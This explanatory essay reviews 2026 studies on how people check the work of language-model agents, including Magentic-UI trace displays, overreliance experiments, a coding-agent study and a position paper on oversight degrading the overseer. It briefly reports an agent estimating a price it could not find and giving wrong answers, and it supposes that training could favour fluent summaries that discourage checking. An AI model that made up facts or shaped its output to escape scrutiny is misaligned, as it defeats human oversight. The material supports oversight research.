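People who supervise language-model agents often return to finished work and must decide whether it is correct. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent's trace helps people make that decision. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions, summaries of them and screenshots.

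In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the people affected noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive, and many checked only the final result.

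The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand and asked 12 people to judge completed tasks:

- **Flowchart.** A diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation.** A written justification with links to the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification.** A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and a list of assumptions the agent had made.

The full trace was available with each.

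| Display | Wrong answers that people caught | Right answers that people accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable or logical. The flowchart may have encouraged this, because a sensible sequence of steps can contain one that was badly executed. A person who reads "search for ticket prices" and then "calculate savings" will find nothing wrong, even if the agent made up one of the prices. The list of assumptions could reveal the made-up price. Each display came with different tasks, so harder questions may explain some of the difference between the displays. The percentages for wrong answers also rest on only about 23 judgements per display.

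In the third study, 12 people used a finished interface that combined the checklist and assumptions with easier access to the agent's steps. The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People found errors faster than with the original display (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). In those cases the interface may have done harm, because confident people have little reason to check again.

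People can also return to a system's output often without reading it carefully. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted believable errors in a language model's responses to 77 people and measured how much the errors influenced their final answers. It found that people who relied heavily on the model often went back to its responses but tended to skim the text and copy all of it, while more careful users read it thoroughly and copied only the parts they needed.

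Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that made an automatic check fail, or had a defect that no check caught. The researchers recorded where people looked, what they clicked, their heart activity and how confident they felt.

Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, frequently with high confidence. Many ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some produced evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish feeling and acting vigilant from oversight that catches problems. They did not compare explanations, but their results suggest that a fluent account of the agent's work is a poor substitute for a test that would fail if the work were defective.

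### When explanations reduce over-reliance

The simulated scout study provides the strongest evidence here that explanations can reduce over-reliance. The experiment with unmanned vehicles and the very small VISTA study also support this.

However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues improved the display without clearly improving people's accuracy, and the scout's two-sensor explanation did not improve decisions. Winikoff found that full explanations of correct behaviour could make people less confident in that behaviour than no explanation.

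An explanation's effect seems to depend on whether it gives people something to compare with other evidence. For example, the scout's microphone readings could conflict with its camera readings. A list of reasonable steps gives people nothing to compare unless they open the web page and check the price.

Checking also takes time, and people decide whether it is worth the effort. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the agent had been right many times. This can be sensible, since nobody needs to verify every line of a throwaway script. But people learn little about rare, serious errors from a run of successes, even though a long run makes checking feel like wasted effort.

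### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

These experiments lasted from about an hour to two hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over months and years, because using AI agents weakens the abilities that people need to supervise them. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has several parts:

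1. An agent's user has to do her own job while also approving a stream of actions, and after enough requests she stops reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.
2. The agent does the work that would have kept her in practice, so she gradually loses the skill to judge it. A beginner may never acquire that skill.
3. She also loses track of the situation, so when something goes wrong she is poorly prepared to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.
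4. Developers may use her approvals to train or evaluate the agent. If she approves whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat the overseer's attention as seriously as the agent's abilities. An interface could have people record their own judgement before they see the agent's, or require an explicit check before a consequential action. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether people catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance.

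This position paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence for lost skills comes from studies of other kinds of automation, research on tasks such as essay writing, and users' own reports. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also felt they were "getting rusty" at coding. The paper infers from how developers train models that the loop through training is possible, but it cites no agent that has gone through the whole loop.

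Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to authorise each step while keeping a long plan in mind. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. These are reasons to doubt that people will adapt quickly, but they don't establish how large the loss of skill is.

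Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but argue that using them takes the same attention and skill that are fading, and that no display can cure the tiredness of approving actions all day. The experiments partly support both sides. Better explanations greatly improved decisions about the faulty scout, while a better interface for Magentic-UI made people faster and more confident but not clearly more accurate.

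Mitchell and colleagues argue that laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now, and that better-aligned agents could make it unnecessary only with advances nobody has demonstrated. They also doubt that training on people's preferences will produce such agents, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable responses even when these make them less critical.

People also oversee agents badly at the start, which is a further difficulty for the argument. Participants in the 2026 experiments missed errors within a single session, before they could have lost any skill. Some of the interviewed users had chosen not to check, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Lost skill, tiredness and a deliberate choice to save effort can all lead to the same careless approval, but they need different remedies. Practice without AI might restore a skill, while a tired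 person needs a break and a person who sees no reason to check needs a better incentive.

Planted errors could help separate these causes. If an employer planted similar errors over a year and people caught fewer as the year went on, even when rested and paid to look, that would be strong evidence that their skills had declined. A comparison group that did the same work without agents would show whether the agents were responsible.
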